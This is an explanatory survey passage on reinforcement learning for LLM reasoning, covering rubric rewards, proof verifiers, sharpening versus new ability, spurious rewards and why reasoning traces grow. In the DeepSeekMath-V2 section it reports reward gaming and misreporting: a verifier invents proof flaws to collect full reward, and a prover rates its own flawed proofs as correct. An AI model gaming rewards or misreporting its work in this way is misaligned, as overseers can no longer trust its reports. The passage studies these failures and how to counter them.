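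A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Some of this gain may reflect how the judge, GPT-4o-mini, grades, since it scored the responses in both training and testing. On GPQA Diamond, where answers are either right or wrong, training with rubrics beat training on the judge's unaided scores by up to 7% in relative terms.

Learned reward models often favour superficial features such as length or formatting. Rubrics leave less room for this because their criteria are specific, and Gunjal and colleagues found that they made judges of every size agree more often with human preferences. The criteria describing mistakes to avoid were less useful. The HealthBench score stayed at 37.2% when they were all removed, possibly because the model that wrote them could not predict which mistakes the trained model would make.

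Judged rewards can still go wrong, as the preference scores did in R1's last stage. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a language model resists hacking well when it compares a short answer with a known one, but that this resistance does not extend to long, open-ended writing.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematics, which an answer check would miss.

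### Combining judges with code

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built a reward for writing, instruction following and advice without any reference answers. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, and another model turns explicit requirements, such as a word limit, into small programs. Each response then gets three scores between 0 and 1: $s_r$ from the rubric, $s_c$ for the share of programs it passes, and $s_g$ for a judge's overall opinion. The reward is

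$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall opinion and shrinks during training. If a polished response scores 0.8 on the rubric and 0.9 overall but fails both of its programs, its reward with $\alpha = 1$ is only 0.57. Good style cannot hide a missed word limit from a program.

The researchers trained four models on 13,000 prompts. The average covers five benchmarks, and IFBench is the one with new, precise instructions that programs check:

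| Model | Average before | Average after | Gain on IFBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.3 | 39.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.4 | 60.1 | 6.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 63.9 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7 | 65.4 | 3.4 |

The largest gain was in creative writing, where Qwen3-4B rose from 59.4 to 79.8, but a language model grades that test and may share the training judge's preferences. The gains on IFBench are harder to explain by shared preferences. Some models improve even with random rewards, so comparing results before and after training reveals little about which part of a reward helped. But Weng and colleagues also removed parts of their reward and found that the reward's three scores complement one another.

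### Grading proofs and the prover's own assessment

Models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative reward model, called a verifier, to grade proofs. The verifier lists the flaws it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier is trained with a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is a mathematician's score.

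When a proof was flawed, this reward let the verifier invent a flaw that wasn't there and still earn full reward, as long as its score was right. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's grade was also part of the reward, some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to get higher grades without reporting flaws more accurately.

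The model that writes the proofs had a similar weakness. When asked to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward therefore covers both the proof and its assessment of the proof:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the prover gives itself, and $m$ is the grade for its written assessment. With $m = 1$, the possible rewards include:

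| Proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure earns a higher reward than hiding it, but a much lower one than a correct proof, so the prover earns the most by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

As the prover improves, its errors become harder to spot, so a fixed verifier would miss more of them. Shao and colleagues therefore kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. To label these proofs, they ran many independent analyses of each one and accepted a reported flaw only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human labelling.

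The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's scores. The system used a great deal of test-time compute. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not train the same model on final answers alone for comparison, so the results show that the whole system works but not how much the new reward contributed.

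The self-assessment also helps the prover decide when to stop. In a simpler test on olympiad problems, the model revised its proof until it gave it full marks or reached a limit of eight attempts. The proofs got better on average as the limit rose, and those the model rated highest were much better than average.

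## Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning or bring out what the model already had?

Reinforcement learning scores only responses that the model writes itself, whatever the reward. Researchers therefore disagree about what the training adds to the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training helps a model reach correct solutions in fewer attempts, but that the base model could already write those solutions. Researchers call this sharpening, because training concentrates probability on fewer responses. Others argue that long or well-designed training, such as NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), yields solutions the base model would practically never write.

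The answer affects how developers spend their computation. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens, more of the budget should go to pretraining.

### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

Both sides rely on pass@k with large values of $k$. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of samples, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 256 samples is

$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$$

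Suppose a benchmark has two such problems. Training raises the success rate on one to 50% and lowers it on the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. The base model overtakes the trained one at 69 attempts. If training had raised both rates, the trained model would have scored higher at any number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, comparing each with a version trained by GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt, but on all six mathematics benchmarks the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

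They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a single training run on olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. The drop was small, though, and most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed.

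On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 problems at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation trains the student on solutions from a stronger teacher, so the student isn't limited to solutions it can already find.

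### Lucky guesses and short training runs

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why pass@k in mathematics cannot settle the dispute.

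To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked, and the trained model had one for 23. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six questions and the trained model for four of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. A program is also unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

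A second objection is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base model. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ProRL improved results on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models were weak. The paper also cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which trained models combined functions in new ways that the base model could not handle. Both results come from tasks that, unlike competition mathematics, are rare in pretraining data.

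*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports some support for each side. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. Short training mostly taught the model to format its work, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

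### Habits the base model brings

Some base models gain much more from reinforcement learning than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B under identical training on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama 30%.

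The researchers counted four behaviours in the models' responses: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach, setting smaller goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning.

To test whether these behaviours caused the gap, they first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well, but placeholder text of the same length left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%. Llama also caught up after extra pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these behaviours.

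These results fit the earlier point that training can only reinforce habits the model already shows sometimes. They don't rule out that Llama could have developed the habits by itself, since the runs were short and used a single game.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing habits, even a poor reward might do it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the answer check with less informative rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and made these gains:

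| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---:|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards unrelated to correctness seldom helped Llama and OLMo2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

Random rewards can train a model because of clipping. They push each token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping these changes would cancel on average. But GRPO's usual clipping range lets a token with probability 0.9 rise to 1, while ignoring further decreases once it falls below 0.72. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

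Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses and predicted the program's output itself, because it had no way to run the code. These responses were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening made Llama models less accurate.

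Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions in pretraining, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) presents evidence from inside the network that training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers.

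A simpler explanation is that the reported starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations did. Some trained models did worse than a properly tested base model. Training may then mainly teach a model to put its answer where the grading program expects it. Shao and colleagues also found that scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt with no relevance to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points.

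None of these explanations covers every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic task for which the model almost never wrote code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) reports gains that contamination does not explain.

Correct rewards may still teach the model something. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code also rose at first, but then declined as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. Shao and colleagues read this as a sign of real learning. A higher score for a Qwen model on an old benchmark is still weak evidence of new ability.

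### Sampling differently from the base model

If training only sharpens a model's probabilities, a different way of sampling should achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each whole response to a power:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

They used $\alpha = 4$, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

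Power sampling applies the power to whole solutions, whereas low-temperature sampling, the usual way of making a model favour its likelier outputs, applies it to one token at a time. Suppose first step A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and first step B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling weights A by $0.4^2$ and B by $0.6^2$, so it chooses A 31% of the time. Power sampling weights A by $0.4^2$ and B by $3 \times 0.2^2$, so it chooses A 57% of the time. Power sampling favours steps that lead to at least one very likely solution.

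Computing these probabilities exactly would require listing every possible response. Karan and Du instead have the model write 192 tokens, pick a random earlier position and rewrite everything after it. They use the base model's probabilities to determine whether to keep the new version. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next 192 tokens. On MATH-500, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

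For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-answer accuracy came close to that of a model trained by GRPO on MATH problems, and was higher on HumanEval, a programming benchmark:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

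Lowering the base model's sampling temperature alone closed two-thirds of its gap with GRPO on MATH-500, so part of GRPO's apparent benefit came from comparing it with a poorly sampled base model. Unlike GRPO, power sampling also preserved the base model's pass@k at large $k$.

However, the GRPO model in this comparison had only modest training. Its responses averaged 671 tokens, far fewer than the thousands that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write. The extra computation that power sampling needs is less of an obstacle, because *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster.

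### Agents and the sharpening tax

Using tools over many turns is rarer in pretraining data than mathematics, so one might expect training to add more there. Oh and colleagues compared 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with their released post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks. They gave the base models a simple prompt and a more lenient parser for their tool calls.

The post-trained models usually did better with one attempt, but the base models often overtook them within 128. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the results for Google's Gemma-4-31B over 128 attempts per task were:

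| Outcome | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks and left it unable to solve many others. The base model overtook it after about three attempts. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model did not overtake its post-trained version within 128 attempts.

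To summarise such curves, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from extra attempts, relative to its failure rate with one. Write $P_k$ for pass@k and $\bar{P}$ for the average of $P_1$ to $P_{K-1}$. The measure is then

$$S(K) = \frac{P_K - \bar{P}}{1 - P_1}$$

The sharpening tax is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the post-trained model's. With $K = 128$, it was positive in 36 of 42 comparisons. But a positive tax does not always mean that the post-trained model solves fewer problems. If a post-trained model solved the same 95% of tasks on every attempt, its $S(K)$ would be zero. The tax would then be positive if the base model's solve rate rose from 10% to 90% as $k$ increased, even though the base model solved fewer tasks at every $k$.

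The study also turned off thinking in the post-trained models that had it, and their post-training included more than reinforcement learning. Its main comparison is therefore weak evidence of how many tasks a reasoning model can solve when it uses its trace. The researchers did find a tax after reinforcement learning alone on a single kind of task, and they reduced it by sampling more randomly on hard tasks during training and less randomly on easy ones.

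*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite for agents trained to use tools. The trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it retrieved, not from what it searched for. The paper attributes the gain to tasks that require combining steps in ways the base model cannot.

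### When training adds ability

The view that reinforcement learning brings out existing ability holds best for tasks that pretraining covered well, including most standard mathematics and programming problems. Reinforcement learning can add new ability when the base model knows the necessary operations but fails at long combinations of them, and it practises on problems that it solves only occasionally.

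The strongest evidence for these conditions comes from the artificial problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Its small models were pretrained only on problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 on problems of that length but never their pass@128. When the models instead trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points. It improved both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

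The model needs some knowledge from pretraining before reinforcement learning can work. When the researchers moved the problems to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. When the setting made up 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on the hardest problems, although the pretraining data included only the simplest problems from that setting.

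The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that these algorithms make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. In GRPO, every rollout would then have an advantage of zero. The proof doesn't rule out progress on problems the base model never solves, because the model can improve on them by practising on easier ones. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher model instead helps with a few problems just out of reach until some rollouts succeed. Pass@256 then improved more consistently than with ordinary training, though part of any new ability may come from the teacher.

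Reinforcement learning can uncover new solutions to some problems while reinforcing mistakes on others. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied both effects in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on traces made of possible continuations, and then applied GRPO to puzzles. On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. Raising the old probabilities to a single power, as in power sampling, described these changes only moderately well. Pass@16 barely changed except in the smallest model they tested this way.

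The results of reinforcement learning also depended on pretraining. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. Small training budgets were best used mostly for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, showed the same link between pretraining and later gains.

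## Why do traces grow during training, and does longer thinking give better answers?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although its reward did not depend on length. Some of this growth was a sign that the model was learning to reason, which is how researchers often interpret it, but common training formulas can also lengthen responses for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

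### Growth from useful steps

In the earlier example, a model checks its work in 10% of its rollouts and gets 40% of those right, compared with 20% of the others. If a rollout takes 2,000 tokens with a check and 1,000 without, the average rollout has 1,100 tokens. The average correct rollout has 1,182, because a larger share of the correct ones include a check. Making correct rollouts more likely therefore makes the average response longer.

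Ideally, only this link between length and reward would change the average length. If long and short rollouts for a question succeeded equally often, their effects on length would cancel, and if short ones succeeded more often, responses would get shorter.

### How GRPO favours long wrong answers

GRPO departs from this ideal because it divides each rollout's loss by the rollout's length, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out. Each token in rollout $i$ then pushes on the model with a weight proportional to $A_i/T_i$, the advantage divided by the length. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the weights are:

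| Rollout | Advantage | Tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong, short | −0.58 | 1,000 | −0.00058 |
| Wrong, long | −0.58 | 10,000 | −0.000058 |
| Correct, short | +1.73 | 1,000 | +0.00173 |
| Correct, long | +1.73 | 10,000 | +0.000173 |

Suppose the two wrong rollouts differ from their first word, with one making a quick guess and the other a long, fruitless calculation. The update lowers the probability of the quick guess's first word ten times as strongly as that of the calculation's first word. Over many updates, a growing share of the model's wrong answers are long. Among correct answers the bias favours short ones, so its overall effect on length depends on how often the model fails.

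Liu and colleagues found the same bias in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined. These implementations divide by response length, although PPO's objective does not. Groups that used this software to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in response length may therefore have reproduced the bias too.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde{A}_i\big), \qquad \tilde{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

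Here $C$ is a constant, such as the token cap, so every token in both wrong rollouts gets the same weight, −0.25/$C$. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. *λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO and DAPO's token-level loss both only partly reduce the length bias.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising, so the bias does not explain all the growth. Once the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. Large gains also did not require very long responses. Training with Dr. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 16.7% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME with a limit of 3,000 tokens, a difference of only eight problems.

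*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence that wrong answers drive the growth. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

### Training on problems the model rarely solves

In PPO, wrong answers can lengthen responses in another way. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its responses grew longer even though the reward was always −0.5.

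PPO commonly multiplies the final reward by 0.95 for each token it moves back through the response. When a response fails, the last token receives the full penalty, while a token 100 positions earlier receives 0.6% of it. The update therefore mainly lowers the probability of the last few tokens, including the one that ended the response, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. For a penalty of −0.5 and a response of $T$ tokens, the average penalty per token is about $-0.5 \times 20/T$, which is −0.01 for 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for 10,000. This assumes that PPO's second network has not fully learned to predict the failure, because the penalty would vanish if it had.

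GRPO has no such effect on these problems, because every advantage is zero when every rollout fails. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on four unsolved problems, its outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that the KL term, the only part of the objective still active, pushed the model toward short responses. Problems the model never solves therefore cannot directly explain growth under GRPO, but problems it occasionally solves can, because their wrong rollouts have negative advantages.

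Fatemi and colleagues dispute part of Liu and colleagues' derivation. A longer rollout's loss is divided by a larger number, but it also sums more terms, so the total need not shrink. They reach a similar conclusion by noting instead that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ended the response, and a positive one raises it. Their objection is weaker when a single early token determines whether the rollout is short or long, because the weight on that token does shrink with length.

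Training can also shorten responses without any length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model on small sets of AIME problems that it solved between 16% and 38% of the time. Accuracy rose and responses became shorter under both PPO and GRPO. After PPO training on eight MATH problems, the model's average response on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. This model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long traces, so its responses could shrink far more than R1-Zero's could at the start of training.

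### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Before this extra training, the same model averaged 3,518 tokens in its correct answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 in its wrong ones. Fatemi and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that concise reasoning goes with accuracy. But hard questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, which could produce the gap even if thinking longer always helped. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of the following responses:

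| Question | Tokens | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 2,000 | 90% |
| Easy | 3,000 | 95% |
| Hard | 10,000 | 30% |
| Hard | 12,000 | 40% |

The longer trace does better on both kinds of question. Yet correct answers average about 4,900 tokens and wrong ones about 10,000.

Liu and colleagues give this explanation for R1-Zero's longer wrong answers, and *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) gives a similar one for a model that reasons about images. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) instead attributes errors on questions about what people believe to excessive thinking. Its evidence is that errors cluster among the longest responses, especially on the hardest benchmark, but difficulty alone could also produce that pattern.

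Comparing long and short responses to the same question removes this problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does this with Qwen3 models and finds that length matters mainly for questions that the model gets right between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, responses near the average length of the correct ones are the most accurate, and much shorter or longer responses are less accurate.

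Liu and colleagues used the same design to test self-reflection, such as rechecking a step. They sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each question and compared the responses that included self-reflection with the rest. On nearly half of the questions, those with self-reflection were no more accurate.

Even within one question, a trace may be long because the model got stuck, so the failure caused the length. Experiments that control the length give stronger evidence. Researchers can make a fixed model stop early or continue, or train otherwise identical models to write different amounts.

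### Overthinking and underthinking

Some of the text in a long trace adds little. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on the sum of 2 and 3. Reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models. QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer after 39 tokens, then wrote 12 more solutions, including one in binary and one in Roman numerals, for a total of 901 tokens.

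Across three sets of mathematics problems, when a response contained a correct answer, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. That first solution generally took up less than 60% of the response's tokens. The models also wrote more separate solutions for easy problems than for hard ones, although their responses got longer overall as difficulty rose.

The extra tokens were worth more on harder problems:

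| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 95.8% | 317 | 86.8% | 593 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 773 | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 1,056 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

These are different models, so their training may also account for some of the differences. The 92% figure does not mean that the later solutions were useless, because a model cannot look up the correct answer to see whether its first answer needs checking.

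On hard problems, models may also abandon good approaches too soon, which *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls underthinking. In wrong answers on the 2024 AIME, reasoning models used 225% more tokens and switched approach far more often than in correct ones. In one case, QwQ began with a promising approach that took 411 tokens. It then switched 24 times, wrote another 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess.

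Wang and colleagues had two other models judge whether each abandoned approach could have worked. The models rated at least one approach as correct in over 70% of wrong responses. However, in a validation test they also rated about 18% of incorrect approaches as correct. If those errors were independent, a response with ten incorrect approaches would have an 87% chance of appearing to contain a correct one, so the 70% figure could be much too high.

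The intervention, which lowered the probability of words that begin a new approach, such as "alternatively", is better evidence. It improved QwQ's accuracy on hard problems without retraining. So a trace can be too long overall and still contain too little work on its best idea.

### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Longer thinking is more expensive and can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls as models think for longer. The researchers built the tasks to show this effect, so the results don't establish that it is common. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, across several studies, accuracy rises at first as thinking gets longer, then declines.

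Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested whether the same happens when models learn to write different amounts. They trained three small models with DAPO, using either no length penalty or penalties of various strengths, and kept the rest of each model's setup the same. In many comparisons on mathematics and programming, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, which scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response and 19.5% with more than 12,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalty, so the best length depends on the model.

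To find out why, the researchers sampled many responses to each question. They measured how often the most common answer was correct, and what share of responses gave some other answer. As responses got longer, the most common answer was correct on more questions, but eventually a larger share of responses gave a different answer.

These two trends can have opposite effects on the accuracy of a single response. Suppose that with shorter traces, a model's most common answer is correct on 60% of questions, the model gives that answer in 80% of its responses to them, and it is never right on the other questions. A single response is then correct 48% of the time. If longer traces raise the first figure to 70% but lower the second to 60%, single-response accuracy falls to 42%, although majority-vote accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

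### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that thinking stops helping comes from an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move.

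"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't think before answering. On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero with or without it. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, traces began to get shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Including a solution method in the prompt did not prevent the collapse.

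Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied with a paper written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen had intended it as satire, according to a post quoted on timkellogg.me (2025), but it identified real flaws:

- In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross under rules about who may be left together. With a boat for three, six or more pairs have no solution, yet the study counted these cases as failures.
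- At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000.
- Several models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen acknowledges having run too few trials for a firm result.

Output limits cannot explain the whole collapse, because it begins well before the limit, as Lawsen also notes. Lawsen attributes this to models cutting long lists short. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles, and the collapse remained. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Cutting the list short would not explain an illegal move so early.

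*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, even when it was asked for only a few moves at a time and so didn't need to produce long outputs. On River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

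These 2025 models did make errors when writing out long sequences of exact moves, and they often thought less about puzzles they could not solve. Those findings have held up, but they don't show that the models lacked the method, since some could express it as a program. Even a 1% chance of error per move would make accuracy fall sharply as the puzzle grew. A model would solve the Tower of Hanoi flawlessly 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten.

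### One long trace or several short ones

The tokens used for one long trace could instead be used for several shorter attempts. Shojaee and colleagues gave models with and without thinking the same total number of tokens and compared their pass@k. The two did about equally well on MATH-500, but thinking had an advantage on the 2024 AIME and a larger one on the 2025 AIME. This could mean that harder problems need longer traces, but they note that the models may also have seen more of the older problems in training.

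Short attempts did better on the easy puzzles, and long traces did better on those of medium difficulty. Neither worked on the hardest ones.

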